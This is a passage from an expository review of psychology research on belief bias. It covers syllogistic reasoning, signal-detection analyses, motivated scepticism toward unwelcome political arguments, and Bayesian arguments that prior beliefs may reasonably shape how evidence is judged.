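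*Effects of belief and logic on syllogistic reasoning* (Ball, Phillips and colleagues, 2006) tracked eye movements to measure how long people inspected the premises of syllogisms. The results favoured selective processing. People spent more time on syllogisms with believable conclusions, as they had in a 2003 study by Thompson and colleagues, whereas selective scrutiny predicts the opposite. However, the 2006 experiment arranged the premises one way in all the valid arguments and another way in all the invalid ones, so the effects of validity could have come from the arrangement.

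In *Belief–logic conflict resolution in syllogistic reasoning*, Stupple and Ball (2008) corrected this flaw. They gave 48 undergraduates 16 syllogisms on a computer that hid both premises and the conclusion. Clicking on a statement revealed it until the mouse moved away, so the computer could record how long each student spent on each statement. In the easier half of the syllogisms, the shared term came at the end of the first premise and the start of the second ("Some artists are beekeepers; no beekeepers are carpenters"). In the harder half, the two uses of the shared term were further apart ("Some beekeepers are artists; no carpenters are beekeepers"). The table shows the share of conclusions that students accepted.

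| Type of argument | Easier order | Harder order |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 76% | 88% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 72% | 60% |
| Invalid, believable | 71% | 61% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 36% | 25% |

The average effect of belief rose from about 20 points to 32 when the order was harder. Stupple and Ball took this as evidence against selective scrutiny, under which harder problems should produce more random errors but no more belief bias. But they were cautious because the harder order didn't reliably reduce the effect of logic, even though it should under nearly every theory.

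Believability alone made no detectable difference to how long students inspected the premises. They spent longer on the premises when the argument was invalid (p = .02) and when belief and logic conflicted (p = .003). Only the parallel-process theory directly predicts the effect of conflict, and Stupple and Ball thought it the strongest contender. But the evidence is weaker for the two kinds of argument this section started with. Students spent longer on invalid arguments with believable conclusions than on those with unbelievable ones, but the difference wasn't reliable (p = .12). The clearer differences were between valid arguments with believable conclusions, which students inspected quickly, and arguments in which belief and logic conflicted.

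A reader could also be slow when belief and logic disagree if she has a single impression of an argument's strength and a threshold that shifts with the believability of its conclusion. Suppose that her d′ is 1 and that her criterion is −0.5 for believable conclusions and 0.5 for unbelievable ones. On average, valid arguments with believable conclusions then fall one standard deviation above her threshold, and invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions fall one standard deviation below it. Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and invalid arguments with believable ones fall, on average, right at the threshold. If close calls take longer, as they do in many simple perceptual tasks, she will be slow on these conflicting arguments without weighing one process against another.

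As Stupple and Ball recount, Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) made people answer quickly and found more belief bias and less sensitivity to logic, as they had predicted. Selective processing theory can explain this, since people in a hurry fall back on their default answer. But so can misinterpreted necessity, and almost any other account in which people recognise a familiar fact faster than they can work through two premises, so the result does little to show which account is right.

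### Sensing validity without effort

All of these accounts treat logical reasoning as slow. Even the parallel-process theory has to assume that people wait for their reasoning to finish before they answer, because otherwise they would usually give the quicker, belief-based answer. Some psychologists, notably Wim De Neys, have since argued that people also sense the structure of simple arguments quickly and without effort, even when they give the wrong answer. In *Eye movements, pupil dilation, and conflict detection in reasoning*, Purcell, Roberts and colleagues found that conflict between belief and logic affected people's accuracy, speed, shifts of gaze and pupil size, both when they judged validity and when they judged only whether the conclusion was believable.

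Researchers often cite slow wrong answers as evidence for this claim. In *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity*, Brisson, Schaeken and colleagues (2018) reported two studies that used simple syllogisms about familiar things such as dogs and Labradors. They compared how long people took to answer wrongly when belief and logic disagreed with how long people took to answer correctly when the two agreed, assuming that anyone who sensed a conflict would hesitate.

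| Form of argument | Wrong answer, belief and logic disagree | Right answer, belief and logic agree |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, without negation | 8.2 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Valid, with negation | 9.7 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Invalid, without negation | 5.6 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| Invalid, with negation | 8.6 seconds | 9.6 seconds |

Brisson and colleagues concluded that people intuitively grasp the valid forms, but found no sign that they intuitively grasp the invalid ones. The roses argument has the third of these forms, so people who wrongly accept it probably don't feel that anything is wrong.

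The response times have a simpler explanation, however. When an argument is valid, the wrong answer to an unbelievable conclusion is "no" and the right answer to a believable one is "yes". When it is invalid, the wrong answer to a believable conclusion is "yes" and the right answer to an unbelievable one is "no". In all four rows, people were faster to say "yes" to something they believed than "no" to something they didn't. That difference alone could produce the whole pattern, even if nobody sensed the logic.

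Better evidence would come from people who aren't trying to judge logic. Morsanyi and Handley (2012) showed people syllogisms and asked how much they liked the final statement. People liked it more when it was a valid conclusion. Morsanyi and Handley proposed that conclusions that fit the premises are easier to take in, and that this ease feels pleasant.

Klauer and Singmann noticed that each conclusion in those experiments was either always valid or always invalid. "Some ice creams are not hot", for example, only appeared as an invalid conclusion. When they showed people the conclusions without any premises, the ratings followed the same pattern as with the full syllogisms, so people might have liked some of the statements better regardless of logic. In *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, Singmann, Klauer and Kellen (2014) repeated one of the original experiments online with 22 native English speakers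 and found the same preference for valid conclusions. They then ran it with 57 people, assigning each conclusion at random to a valid or an invalid argument, and the preference disappeared, though people still liked believable conclusions more than unbelievable ones. A pooled analysis of three studies with random assignment also favoured the hypothesis that validity has no effect on liking.

### Logic or matching words

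Validity also appears to interfere when people judge whether a conclusion is believable. One argument has the premises "If the tumour disappears, then the cancer is cured" and "The tumour disappears", and the conclusion "The cancer is cured". People find the same conclusion less believable when the first premise is changed to "If the tumour disappears, then the cancer progresses". They may sense that the first version is valid, or they may notice only that its conclusion repeats the wording of its premises, while the conclusion of the second version clashes with the wording of its premises.

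*Logical intuitions or matching heuristics* (2025), by Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens, separates the two explanations by reversing the argument: "If the tumour disappears, then the cancer is cured. The cancer is cured. Therefore, the tumour disappeared." This is invalid because something else might have cured the cancer, but the conclusion still matches the wording of the first premise. If the first premise instead begins "If the tumour grows", the argument is still invalid and the wording no longer matches. Someone who senses logic should treat both arguments alike, whereas someone who goes by wording should prefer the first.

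In the first experiment, 202 students judged 32 arguments before a short lesson in logic and 32 after it. On each trial, a cue indicated whether to judge validity or believability. When students judged believability before the lesson, they accepted valid ordinary arguments about 48 percentage points more often than invalid ones. Among reversed arguments, which are all invalid, they accepted those with matching wording about 46 points more often than those without. So matching wording had nearly the same effect whether or not the argument was valid.

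The lesson used diagrams to explain why the ordinary argument is valid and the reversed one isn't. When students judged validity, it cut the advantage of matching wording in reversed arguments from 81 points to 50. When they judged believability, the advantage fell only from 46 to 37, a change that could easily be zero. But the students hadn't learned the material well, scoring 67% on a test at the end of the lesson. Ghasemi and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 130 other students saw simpler arguments and took the lesson up to three times, until they scored 90%. The advantage in validity judgements now fell from 93 points to 21, while in believability judgements it didn't shrink and may have grown slightly. Leaving out the 32 students who never reached 90% made little difference.

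These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people automatically apply rules of logic when they judge believability, but they don't show that wording is the only alternative explanation. A cured cancer is some evidence that the tumour has gone, so a student judging believability might sensibly take it into account. Ghasemi and his co-authors acknowledge this possibility. The lesson doesn't rule it out, because students learned that the reversed conclusion isn't certain but were given no reason to think it unlikely. Logic may also play a small part, since the gap in the second experiment's believability judgements was 72 points for ordinary arguments and 55 for reversed ones. Valid arguments with mismatched wording would have tested this more directly, but the experiments included none.

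### Ability and thinking style

Stupple and Ball cite earlier work by Stanovich and West in which people of higher general intelligence were better at resisting belief bias. That result can be reconciled with the 2018 meta-analysis, which found that belief made more difference to accuracy among people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test. This more reflective group reasoned better than the other group about both believable and unbelievable conclusions, but its lead was larger for unbelievable ones (0.89 in d′, against 0.36).

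Selective processing theory offers a mechanism. Looking for a counterexample to an argument improves accuracy only if the reader can find one when it exists and can tell when it doesn't. An able reader who doubts the conclusion that some cigarettes aren't addictive will find the counterexample, in which all cigarettes are addictive. A weaker reader may look just as hard and still have to guess. In *When logic and belief collide*, Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011) interpreted differences between people's reasoning times as support for the theory. Trippas and colleagues describe its newer version as predicting that belief will affect the reasoning of more able thinkers most.

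People may differ in strategy as well as skill. Ghasemi and colleagues discuss work by Markovits and others in which some people look for counterexamples, while others use what they know to estimate how likely the conclusion is. People using the second strategy are judging probability more than they are reasoning badly about validity, so they naturally count a believable conclusion in an argument's favour.

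### What survives if belief mostly moves the threshold

The pooled evidence suggests that, on average, belief makes almost no difference to how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. If so, several of these accounts explain something that usually doesn't happen. Selective scrutiny fits this evidence worst. If people didn't examine believable arguments at all, they couldn't tell which were valid, but in the meta-analysis they did so about as well as for unbelievable arguments. Mental-model theory has a similar problem if everyone is supposed to look for counterexamples only to conclusions they doubt. Misinterpreted necessity also predicts a difference in accuracy, and it can't explain why belief affects judgments of valid arguments.

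Stupple and Ball's acceptance rates suggest that the effect can vary a lot. Under the simple signal detection model, the students' d′ in the easier order was 0.15 for believable conclusions and 0.94 for unbelievable ones, a large difference in the direction the traditional theories predict. In the harder order it was 0.90 and 0.93, so belief apparently moved only the threshold. These figures come from averages across 48 people, which can mislead, and nobody has explained why the students were so poor at judging believable arguments in the easier order. But the same people produced very different results in the two orders, so any account that predicts one fixed pattern is probably wrong.

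Selective processing theory fits the evidence best, though it needs some revision. In this theory, people by default accept believable conclusions and reject unbelievable ones, which shifts their threshold for accepting an argument and doesn't require a difference in accuracy. Mainly able and reflective people would then complete the biased search for scenes that confirm or refute the conclusion, which would explain why the effect on accuracy appears in some groups but not in the average. The parallel-process theory also fits if belief pushes people equally towards accepting valid and invalid arguments.

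## How people rate arguments for and against their own views

Arguments about abortion, gun control and the death penalty involve people's wishes as well as their beliefs, because people care about these issues. Participants in syllogism experiments seldom care whether, for example, cigarettes are addictive. Political arguments have no standard as clear as logical validity, so most of the classic experiments compared how people on opposite sides rated the same material.

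### Two studies of the death penalty

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 undergraduates, some for capital punishment and some against it, descriptions of two invented studies of whether it deters murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The two studies had opposite results. Half of the students read that the before-and-after comparison found a deterrent effect, and the rest read that the comparison of neighbouring states did.

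Supporters and opponents each found the study that agreed with them more convincing. A difference in the quality of the methods can't explain this, since each method supported deterrence for half the students. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents said they had become more opposed. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, point out that this polarization follows from the ratings. If the favourable study moves a supporter two points towards her view and the unfavourable study moves her one point away, she ends up a point more in favour after reading evenly balanced evidence.

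Lord and his co-authors thought that students accepted evidence for their own views at face value and looked critically at evidence against them. Their experiment doesn't test this very directly. Each study came with a list of criticisms and replies to them, so the students didn't have to look for flaws themselves. They clearly gave the same flaws different weight depending on which side a study supported, but they may have spent as long thinking about one study as the other.

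Studies have found less consistently that reading arguments polarizes people's attitudes than that people rate arguments for their own side more highly. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies with essays on two controversial issues, and people again strongly favoured the essays on their own side. On capital punishment, people also reported that their attitudes had become more extreme, but their attitudes measured before and after reading showed no such change. People who say that an essay has strengthened their view may only mean that they still hold it.

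*Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguishes polarization, in which people move from a moderate position to an extreme one, from the shift from no opinion to a moderate one, which is to be expected after an hour spent on the subject. Earlier work had grouped the two changes together. Polarization did occur in the study, but infrequently.

Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments comparing people randomly assigned to read a piece of evidence with people who hadn't read it. They found no sign that evidence against people's views strengthened those views. This is consistent with the ratings, since a person can call a study weak because she dislikes its result and still shift her view slightly towards it.

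### Measuring scrutiny

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Ditto and Lopez tested whether people check unwelcome evidence more carefully by watching students take a fake medical test. The students put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly detected an enzyme deficiency linked to pancreatic disorders. The strip never changed colour. Some students believed this meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Those who seemed to have the deficiency took longer to decide that the test had finished and were more likely to test themselves again. They also thought of more things in their recent lives that might have affected the result, and rated the test as less accurate.

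In one of Ditto and Lopez's experiments, students had to decide which of two people was more intelligent, expecting to work with whomever they chose. They needed less information to conclude that a dislikable person was the less intelligent of the two than to conclude that he was the more intelligent. The researchers described this as a difference in decision criteria, meaning that people need less information before they stop looking when they like what they have found so far.

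These experiments come closer than the death-penalty study to isolating the effect of wishes, because few students had any opinion about the enzyme. In a similar experiment by Ziva Kunda, which Edwards and Smith describe, people read that caffeine is linked to a disease that only women get, and women found the argument weaker than men did. These experiments don't completely separate wishes from expectations. Most people expect to be healthy, so a bad result is surprising as well as unwelcome, and it makes sense to check a surprising result.

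To measure how people scrutinize arguments, Edwards and Smith had 54 University of Michigan students read 14 arguments, one for each side of seven issues. Each argument had a single premise. One, for example, argued that the death penalty should be abolished because it may kill innocent people. Edwards and Smith asked the students to judge how far the conclusion followed from the premise, whether or not they agreed with it. The students had stated their opinions on the issues four to six weeks earlier, and the main analysis included only those with fairly strong opinions.

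On five of the seven issues, students rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it. The two exceptions were executing murderers under 16 and randomly checking drivers' alcohol levels, which the students said they knew relatively little about. Students also spent longer reading the opposing arguments. Afterwards, they had three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions. When the conclusion opposed their view, they generally wrote more, and most of what they wrote attacked it.

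Edwards and Smith explain this with a disconfirmation model, in which reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader deliberately searches her memory for reasons to reject it, which takes time, and whatever she finds lowers her rating. If the argument agrees with her beliefs, she skips the search. The model differs from the simpler idea that people merely remember more arguments for their own side, under which they should spend about as long on arguments for either side and produce about as much material for each.

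This account has some gaps. Students rated the arguments before listing their objections, and saw only the conclusion while listing them, so the objections could be justifications for ratings they had already made. Opposing arguments may also take longer to read because they are less familiar. Edwards and Smith doubt this, partly because people who read for longer also tended to list more thoughts, but they didn't measure familiarity. The reading times are also less consistent than the ratings. When the researchers included students with moderate views, opinion was reliably correlated with the ratings of ten of the 14 arguments, but with the reading times of only five.

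In their second experiment, on the role of feelings, 85 Brown University students who were moderately knowledgeable about the death penalty judged the argument about killing innocent people. Those who disagreed with it listed 5.2 thoughts on average, and those who agreed listed 3.5. Among the students who disagreed, those with strong feelings rated the argument lower and wrote more objections than those with weaker feelings. But many of the extra objections repeated a point the student had already made, perhaps because people are lenient towards their own arguments. The number of objections can therefore overstate how much checking someone has done.

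In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge asked students to be even-handed while rating arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger, spent more time on the opposing ones and wrote more objections to them. These effects were clearest among students who knew a lot about politics or held strong opinions. When they could choose what to read, students also preferred sources on their own side, but that is a bias in searching for arguments rather than in judging them.

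Other researchers haven't always found the difference in reading time. *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness* (Wolfe and Kurby, 2016) describes two earlier experiments with longer one-sided texts, in which people's agreement with a text rarely predicted how long they spent reading it or how much they remembered.

### Political syllogisms

These experiments can't show whether people get better or worse at judging arguments when they care about the conclusion, because that requires a mix of good and bad arguments. For this reason, Gampa and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, went back to syllogisms but gave them political conclusions. In three studies, liberals and conservatives judged whether arguments with liberal or conservative conclusions were logically sound. Both groups were better at spotting flawed arguments for the other side's conclusions,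 but worse at recognizing valid ones.

The paper's subtitle is *Ideology Impairs Sound Reasoning*, but a shift in the threshold would produce the same pattern. The table shows how often a liberal would answer correctly if she had a d′ of 1 for every argument, with a criterion of −0.5 for liberal conclusions and 0.5 for conservative ones.

| Type of argument | Liberal conclusion | Conservative conclusion |
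|---|---|---|
| Valid | 84% | 50% |
| Invalid | 50% | 84% |

She correctly rejects far more of the flawed conservative arguments, but she also wrongly rejects far more of the valid conservative ones. Her accuracy is still 67% for both sides. With a criterion of zero throughout, she would be right 69% of the time, which is only slightly better.

People who are more prone to belief bias with syllogisms may not be more likely to favour their own side when judging other kinds of argument. Wolfe and Kurby cite a 2012 study by Thompson and Evans in which how much belief bias people showed in formal reasoning didn't predict how much they showed with informal arguments.

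### Signal detection with everyday claims

Wolfe and Kurby measured d′ with informal arguments. Students read one-sentence arguments about whether spanking is an effective punishment and whether television violence causes real violence. In half of them, the reason supported the claim. For example, one argument was that spanking doesn't work because parents who use it early still need it just as often years later. In the other half, the reason was irrelevant, as in the argument that television violence causes real violence because children often comment on violent shows while watching them. The students judged each argument "acceptable" or "flawed". Wolfe and Kurby call this judging soundness, although they mean only whether the reason supports the claim.

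All 40 students in the first experiment had an opinion on both topics. They accepted arguments for claims they believed more readily than arguments for claims they didn't, but they distinguished good from bad arguments equally well on both sides. The second experiment, with 118 students, included people without a firm opinion, to test whether strong opinions of any kind cloud judgement. These neutral students were no better at telling good arguments from bad ones. A third experiment, with 173 students, gave the same result as the first.

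In the third experiment, students also answered 18 questions from the Law School Admission Test. Those with higher scores were better at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones (correlations between .21 and .29), but they shifted their threshold just as much as the others did. By contrast, when Stanovich and West (1997) asked people to rate the rebuttals in short dialogues, those whose ratings were closer to experts' ratings relied less on their own beliefs.

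The experiments may have missed an effect on d′. Each student judged only five good and five bad arguments for each side of a topic, so the individual estimates are rough and could hide a modest difference. The bad arguments were also so plainly irrelevant that students could reject them without the careful search that Edwards and Smith describe. Still, the criterion differed reliably in all three experiments, while d′ did not differ reliably in any of them.

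In a larger and more varied test, reported in *On being drawn to different types of arguments* (2024), 249 people in Britain judged 48 short arguments as "strong" or "weak" while a computer recorded their mouse movements. The arguments concerned the death penalty, compensation for victims of phishing and the urgency of action on climate change. They appealed to consequences, analogies, typical signs or authorities, and half of them broke the accepted rules for arguments of their type, for example by citing an authority with no expertise in the subject.

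People judged an argument's quality correctly 81% of the time when it matched their opinion, meaning the argument was strong and for their own side or weak and for the other. When quality and opinion conflicted, they were right only 47% of the time. They rated weak arguments for their own side as weak in 58% of cases, and strong arguments for the other side as strong in 36%. The simple signal detection model can produce this drop without any difference in people's ability to tell strong arguments from weak ones. A d′ of 0.8 for both sides, with criteria of about −0.48 and 0.48, gives 81% and 47%.

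The mouse movements and response times showed little sign that people struggled when their opinion conflicted with the argument's quality. Their median response time was 4.95 seconds when there was a conflict and 4.97 seconds when there wasn't. When there was a conflict, they were about a tenth of a second slower to give the right answer than to side with their opinion. These comparisons don't test for asymmetric scrutiny, because each group of arguments contained some from both sides. They do suggest that a large bias can appear in little more time than it takes to read the argument. Edwards and Smith's students, by comparison, spent about 12 seconds on each argument before they began to rate it.

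People answered so quickly that some may not have read to the end. Almost a quarter of the responses took a second or less, and each argument began with its claim, so people could have answered as soon as they knew which side it was on. Leaving out the fastest responses didn't change the conclusions. People also criticized their own side's weak arguments more than half the time, which they couldn't have done from the claim alone.

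### The everyday belief bias task

Political arguments on social media are longer than a sentence, and the bad ones aren't always obviously bad. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, developed the everyday belief bias task to study how people judge such arguments. Participants first rate eight political claims from 1 (extremely false) to 7 (extremely true). They then read one argument about each claim and rate its quality from 1 (extremely bad) to 6 (extremely good).

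In the original experiments, the good arguments came from established public debate, and the bad ones relied on fallacies such as circular reasoning or appeals to popularity. People preferred the good arguments, but whether an argument agreed with their beliefs affected their ratings about two and a half times as much as its quality did. Asking people for their opinions first might have prompted them to rate arguments to match, so the researchers varied the order of the two tasks and were open about the procedure. The results were much the same.

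*Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) compared how 152 Americans judged particular kinds of bad argument, each 75 words long. An inconsistent argument placed evidence against its conclusion between two pieces of evidence for it. One defended legal abortion as safe and as protecting women's autonomy, but said halfway through that abortion treats human lives as disposable. An authority-based argument relied on endorsements, such as President Biden's support for abortion rights.

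On average, people rated good arguments 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones, and inconsistent ones 0.66 points higher than those based on authority. Ratings rose by about a third of a point with each step on the belief scale, or 1.95 points from one end to the other. The researchers compared this with the 1.45-point difference between good and authority-based arguments, the largest effect of quality they found.

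Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) used only good and inconsistent arguments in a follow-up, *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*. Their 112 participants rated good arguments 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones. Ratings also rose by 0.20 points (95% interval 0.15 to 0.25) for each step up the belief scale, or 1.2 points across the full scale. Belief and quality didn't interact, so the gap between ratings of good and inconsistent arguments was about the same whether people agreed or disagreed with the claim.

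The researchers again concluded that prior belief matters more than quality. But the 1.2-point gap is between people who find a claim extremely false and people who find it extremely true, while the 0.68-point gap is between two kinds of argument that the researchers chose. People who find a claim slightly true are two steps above those who find it slightly false, so their ratings should differ by only 0.40 points. Belief has to differ by more than three steps to match the effect of quality.

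The choice of bad arguments matters just as much. In the 2024 experiment, the difference in ratings across the full range of belief was about two and a half times the difference between good and inconsistent arguments, but only a third larger than the difference between good and authority-based ones. If the bad arguments had been terrible, quality might well have had a larger effect than belief. The experiments show that belief substantially affects how people rate ordinary political arguments, but they can't establish that it has a larger effect than quality in general, because that depends on how much each of them varies.

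The follow-up also tested a possible explanation. An argument that fits a reader's beliefs may remind her of other facts in its favour, and she may give the argument credit for them. If so, she should later have trouble remembering what the argument contained. She should correctly recognize more of the statements she agrees with that were in it, but also wrongly recognize more of those that weren't. The researchers therefore gave participants a surprise memory test of ten statements per argument.

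People could tell old statements from new ones, but overall, how sure they were of having seen a statement did not reliably depend on whether it fitted their beliefs. For the inconsistent arguments, sureness differed slightly between the least and most agreeable statements, by a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. That is too little to explain the ratings, particularly since the good arguments showed no such difference and their ratings also depended on belief.

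An earlier analysis produced a different result for discriminability. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, a 2023 conference abstract, Deans-Browne and Singmann analysed data from one of their previous experiments in two ways. When they analysed the ratings directly, belief and quality again didn't interact. When they reduced each rating to "good" or "bad" and used a signal detection model, people distinguished good from bad arguments better the stronger their beliefs about them were. The researchers hadn't expected an effect in this direction.

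Both results can be true of the same data, for the same reason that the interaction index is misleading. Suppose that people with middling beliefs rate 50% of the good arguments and 30% of the bad ones as good, while people who strongly agree rate 95% and 75% as good. Both gaps are 20 points, but d′ is 0.52 for the first group and 0.97 for the second. A finding of "no interaction" on a rating scale is therefore weak evidence that belief doesn't affect discriminability. The signal detection result isn't decisive either, because it depends on where the researchers divide good ratings from bad ones and on whether the model suits such data. Nobody seems to have checked the model's suitability here as thoroughly as for syllogisms.

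FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the original work. This was the 2024 experiment by the same group, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Numbers, partisans and replications

Some psychologists have argued that people who reason well are more biased, because they are better at finding fault with what they dislike. The most famous evidence comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They gave Americans a small table of made-up results and asked what it showed. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse.

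Kahan and his colleagues showed participants a table of results for a skin cream. The cream did more harm than good, since 75% of the people who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. But at a glance it seems to work, because the biggest number in the table is the 223 users who improved. People who were good with numbers were more likely to get this right. Other participants saw the same figures presented as data on whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. They were more accurate when the right answer suited their politics, and the difference was largest among the most numerate. The researchers took this to mean that numerate people do the harder calculation mainly when they don't like the easy answer.

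If they are right, this is a clear case of asymmetric scrutiny. People would be using a skill on one side of an issue and not the other, which would change how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. But replications have given mixed results. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication, committing to their analysis in advance, and didn't find that numerate people were more biased than others. There is stronger evidence that politics affects how people read such tables than that numeracy makes the bias worse.

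*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2019) combined 51 experiments, with over 18,000 participants in total, to measure the broader tendency to favour one's own side. Each experiment compared how people judged the same information when it supported their politics and when it challenged them. The average correlation between whether information supported people's politics and how favourably they judged it was .245, a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. It was .235 for liberals and .255 for conservatives, and Ditto and colleagues concluded that the two groups are about equally biased.

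In *False Equivalence* (2019), Baron and Jost disputed the conclusion that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. They argued that many of the experiments behind it can't distinguish bias from a reasonable use of prior beliefs, so equal correlations in the two groups needn't mean equal bias. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) made a related criticism of experiments on politically motivated reasoning. Changing which party a piece of evidence favours also changes how well it fits people's prior beliefs, so a harsher rating doesn't show that people were trying to protect their political views.

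The two criticisms weaken the case for calling these ratings "motivated", though they don't cast doubt on the ratings themselves. Outside studies like those with the test strip and the caffeine article, researchers have mostly shown that people rate arguments in line with their opinions, and have seldom shown that wishes are the cause. Even Edwards and Smith left motives out of their model, although their finding about strong feelings suggests that motives play some part. Whether it is a mistake to rate evidence this way is a separate question.

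### Checking more or rating lower

Nearly every experiment here found that people judge unwelcome arguments or evidence more harshly. Far fewer measured how carefully people checked them, and fewer still could have detected a change in ability.

| Experiment | Evidence on scrutiny | Evidence on ability |
|---|---|---|
| Lord and colleagues | None directly; students received ready-made criticisms | None |
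| Ditto and Lopez | Longer waits and more retests after bad news | None |
| Edwards and Smith | Longer reading and more objections, some repeated | None |
| Taber and Lodge | More time and more objections | None |
| Gampa and colleagues | None | Errors that a shifted threshold could explain |
| Wolfe and Kurby | None | No reliable difference in d′ |
| *On being drawn to different types of arguments* | No slowing when opinion and quality conflicted | Errors that a shifted threshold could explain |
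| Everyday belief bias task | None | Depends on the analysis |

The evidence for asymmetric scrutiny therefore comes mainly from the second, third and fourth rows. The medical test is the most persuasive of these, because people wait and retest before they reach a verdict, whereas they may list objections after reaching one. The experiments in the other rows show only that ratings shift, which could happen without people checking anything more closely.

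If people look harder at arguments they dislike, they should be better at telling good ones from bad. Ditto, Scepansky and colleagues (1998) found something like this in *Motivated Sensitivity to Preference-Inconsistent Information*. Participants received a flattering or an unflattering assessment from someone who had either been free to write what they liked or been given no choice. Those who read an unflattering assessment took more account of whether the writer had a choice than those who read a flattering one. Wolfe and Kurby's students, however, were no better at judging arguments they disagreed with.

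One possible reason is that extra thought improved people's judgment in one task but not the other. A person who wonders why someone criticized her will soon realize that the critic had no choice, which does make the criticism less informative. A student who dislikes an argument about spanking can easily come up with objections to its conclusion, but they apply equally to good and bad arguments for that conclusion. Searching for them takes time and lowers his rating without helping him notice whether the reason supports the claim.

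## When prior belief should count

Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, describe a supervisor who has reviewed an employee's work, spoken to a dozen of his co-workers and concluded that he is doing badly. Another co-worker then says the employee is very capable. The supervisor has no particular reason to think this co-worker less reliable than the others, but she will probably decide that he is a poor judge of people or saw the employee on an unusually good day. Gerber and Green think her conclusion is reasonable. If people who find fault with evidence against their own side reason as she does, many of the lopsided ratings of studies and political arguments aren't mistakes.

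The defence rests on Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

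Hahn and Oaksford applied this rule to everyday arguments in 2007, treating the reason someone gives as evidence for a claim. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, compare two arguments of the same form. One is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. The other is that a drug is safe because fifty studies in a medical journal found no side effects. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer the second argument, but its likelihood ratio is higher. Fifty studies would probably have found side effects if there were any, whereas nobody would have managed to disprove ghosts whether or not they exist.

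### Trusting a surprising report less

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.8 probability that coffee protects the heart. She doesn't drink coffee and doesn't care whether this is true. A health columnist she has never read before reports that it isn't. She thinks there is a 0.5 probability that he is reliable, in which case he gets such questions right 90% of the time. If he isn't reliable, he gets them right 50% of the time.

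In 1,000 hypothetical cases like this one, the columnist is reliable in 500. Coffee protects the heart in 400 of those 500, and in 40 of them he wrongly reports that it doesn't. In the other 100 it doesn't protect the heart, and he correctly reports this in 90. In the 500 cases where he is unreliable, he reports against coffee 250 times, and coffee does protect the heart in 200 of those. He reports against coffee in 380 cases altogether. He is reliable in 130 of them (0.34), and coffee protects the heart in 240 (0.63).

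| The reader's probability that | Before the report | After a report for coffee | After a report against coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee protects the heart | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| The columnist is reliable | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

She trusts the columnist much more if he agrees with her, although she knew nothing about him beforehand and has no stake in the answer. A second reader, whose prior is 0.2, would trust him more if he reported against coffee. Their ratings of his work would look much like those of the students who read about the death penalty.

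Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that scientists on both sides of the controversy over extrasensory perception, parapsychologists and their critics, judged research reports to be better when the results agreed with their beliefs. Koehler thought this might be defensible. A physicist who reads that somebody has moved a pencil by thought should suspect an error in the experiment even if she can't find one.

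However, the report still lowers the coffee reader's probability from 0.80 to 0.63, and it would lower the second reader's from 0.20 to 0.10. In Gerber and Green's model too, people should move towards evidence they find unconvincing. Bayes' theorem therefore doesn't justify a reader who dismisses the report and stays at 0.80.

Her doubts about the columnist do limit how far she should move. Even if he were always right when reliable, his report would lower her probability only to 0.57, because he might be guessing. Hahn and colleagues tested whether people understand that the strength of evidence and the reliability of its source work together. They asked 97 sixth-form students how convinced someone should be by arguments such as that a drug is safe because experiments had found no side effects. The students rated arguments higher when they cited fifty experiments rather than one, and when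 they came from a report in the journal *Science* rather than a circular email. Arguments with both strong evidence and a reliable source got especially high ratings, as the Bayesian account predicts. People can evidently weigh sources sensibly, at least when they have no strong opinion of their own.

Gerber and Green also looked for this kind of movement in opinion polls. Democrats and Republicans nearly always disagree about how well a president is doing, but they may still respond to events in the same way. Between 1953 and 1988, yearly changes in the two groups' approval of the president were correlated at 0.77. Each party's supporters also followed changes in independents' approval about as closely when the news was bad for their party as when it was good. These results count against the idea that partisans simply ignore bad news, but with only 29 yearly changes to analyse, the researchers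 could have missed a moderate bias, and their data end in 1988.

### Counting the same belief twice

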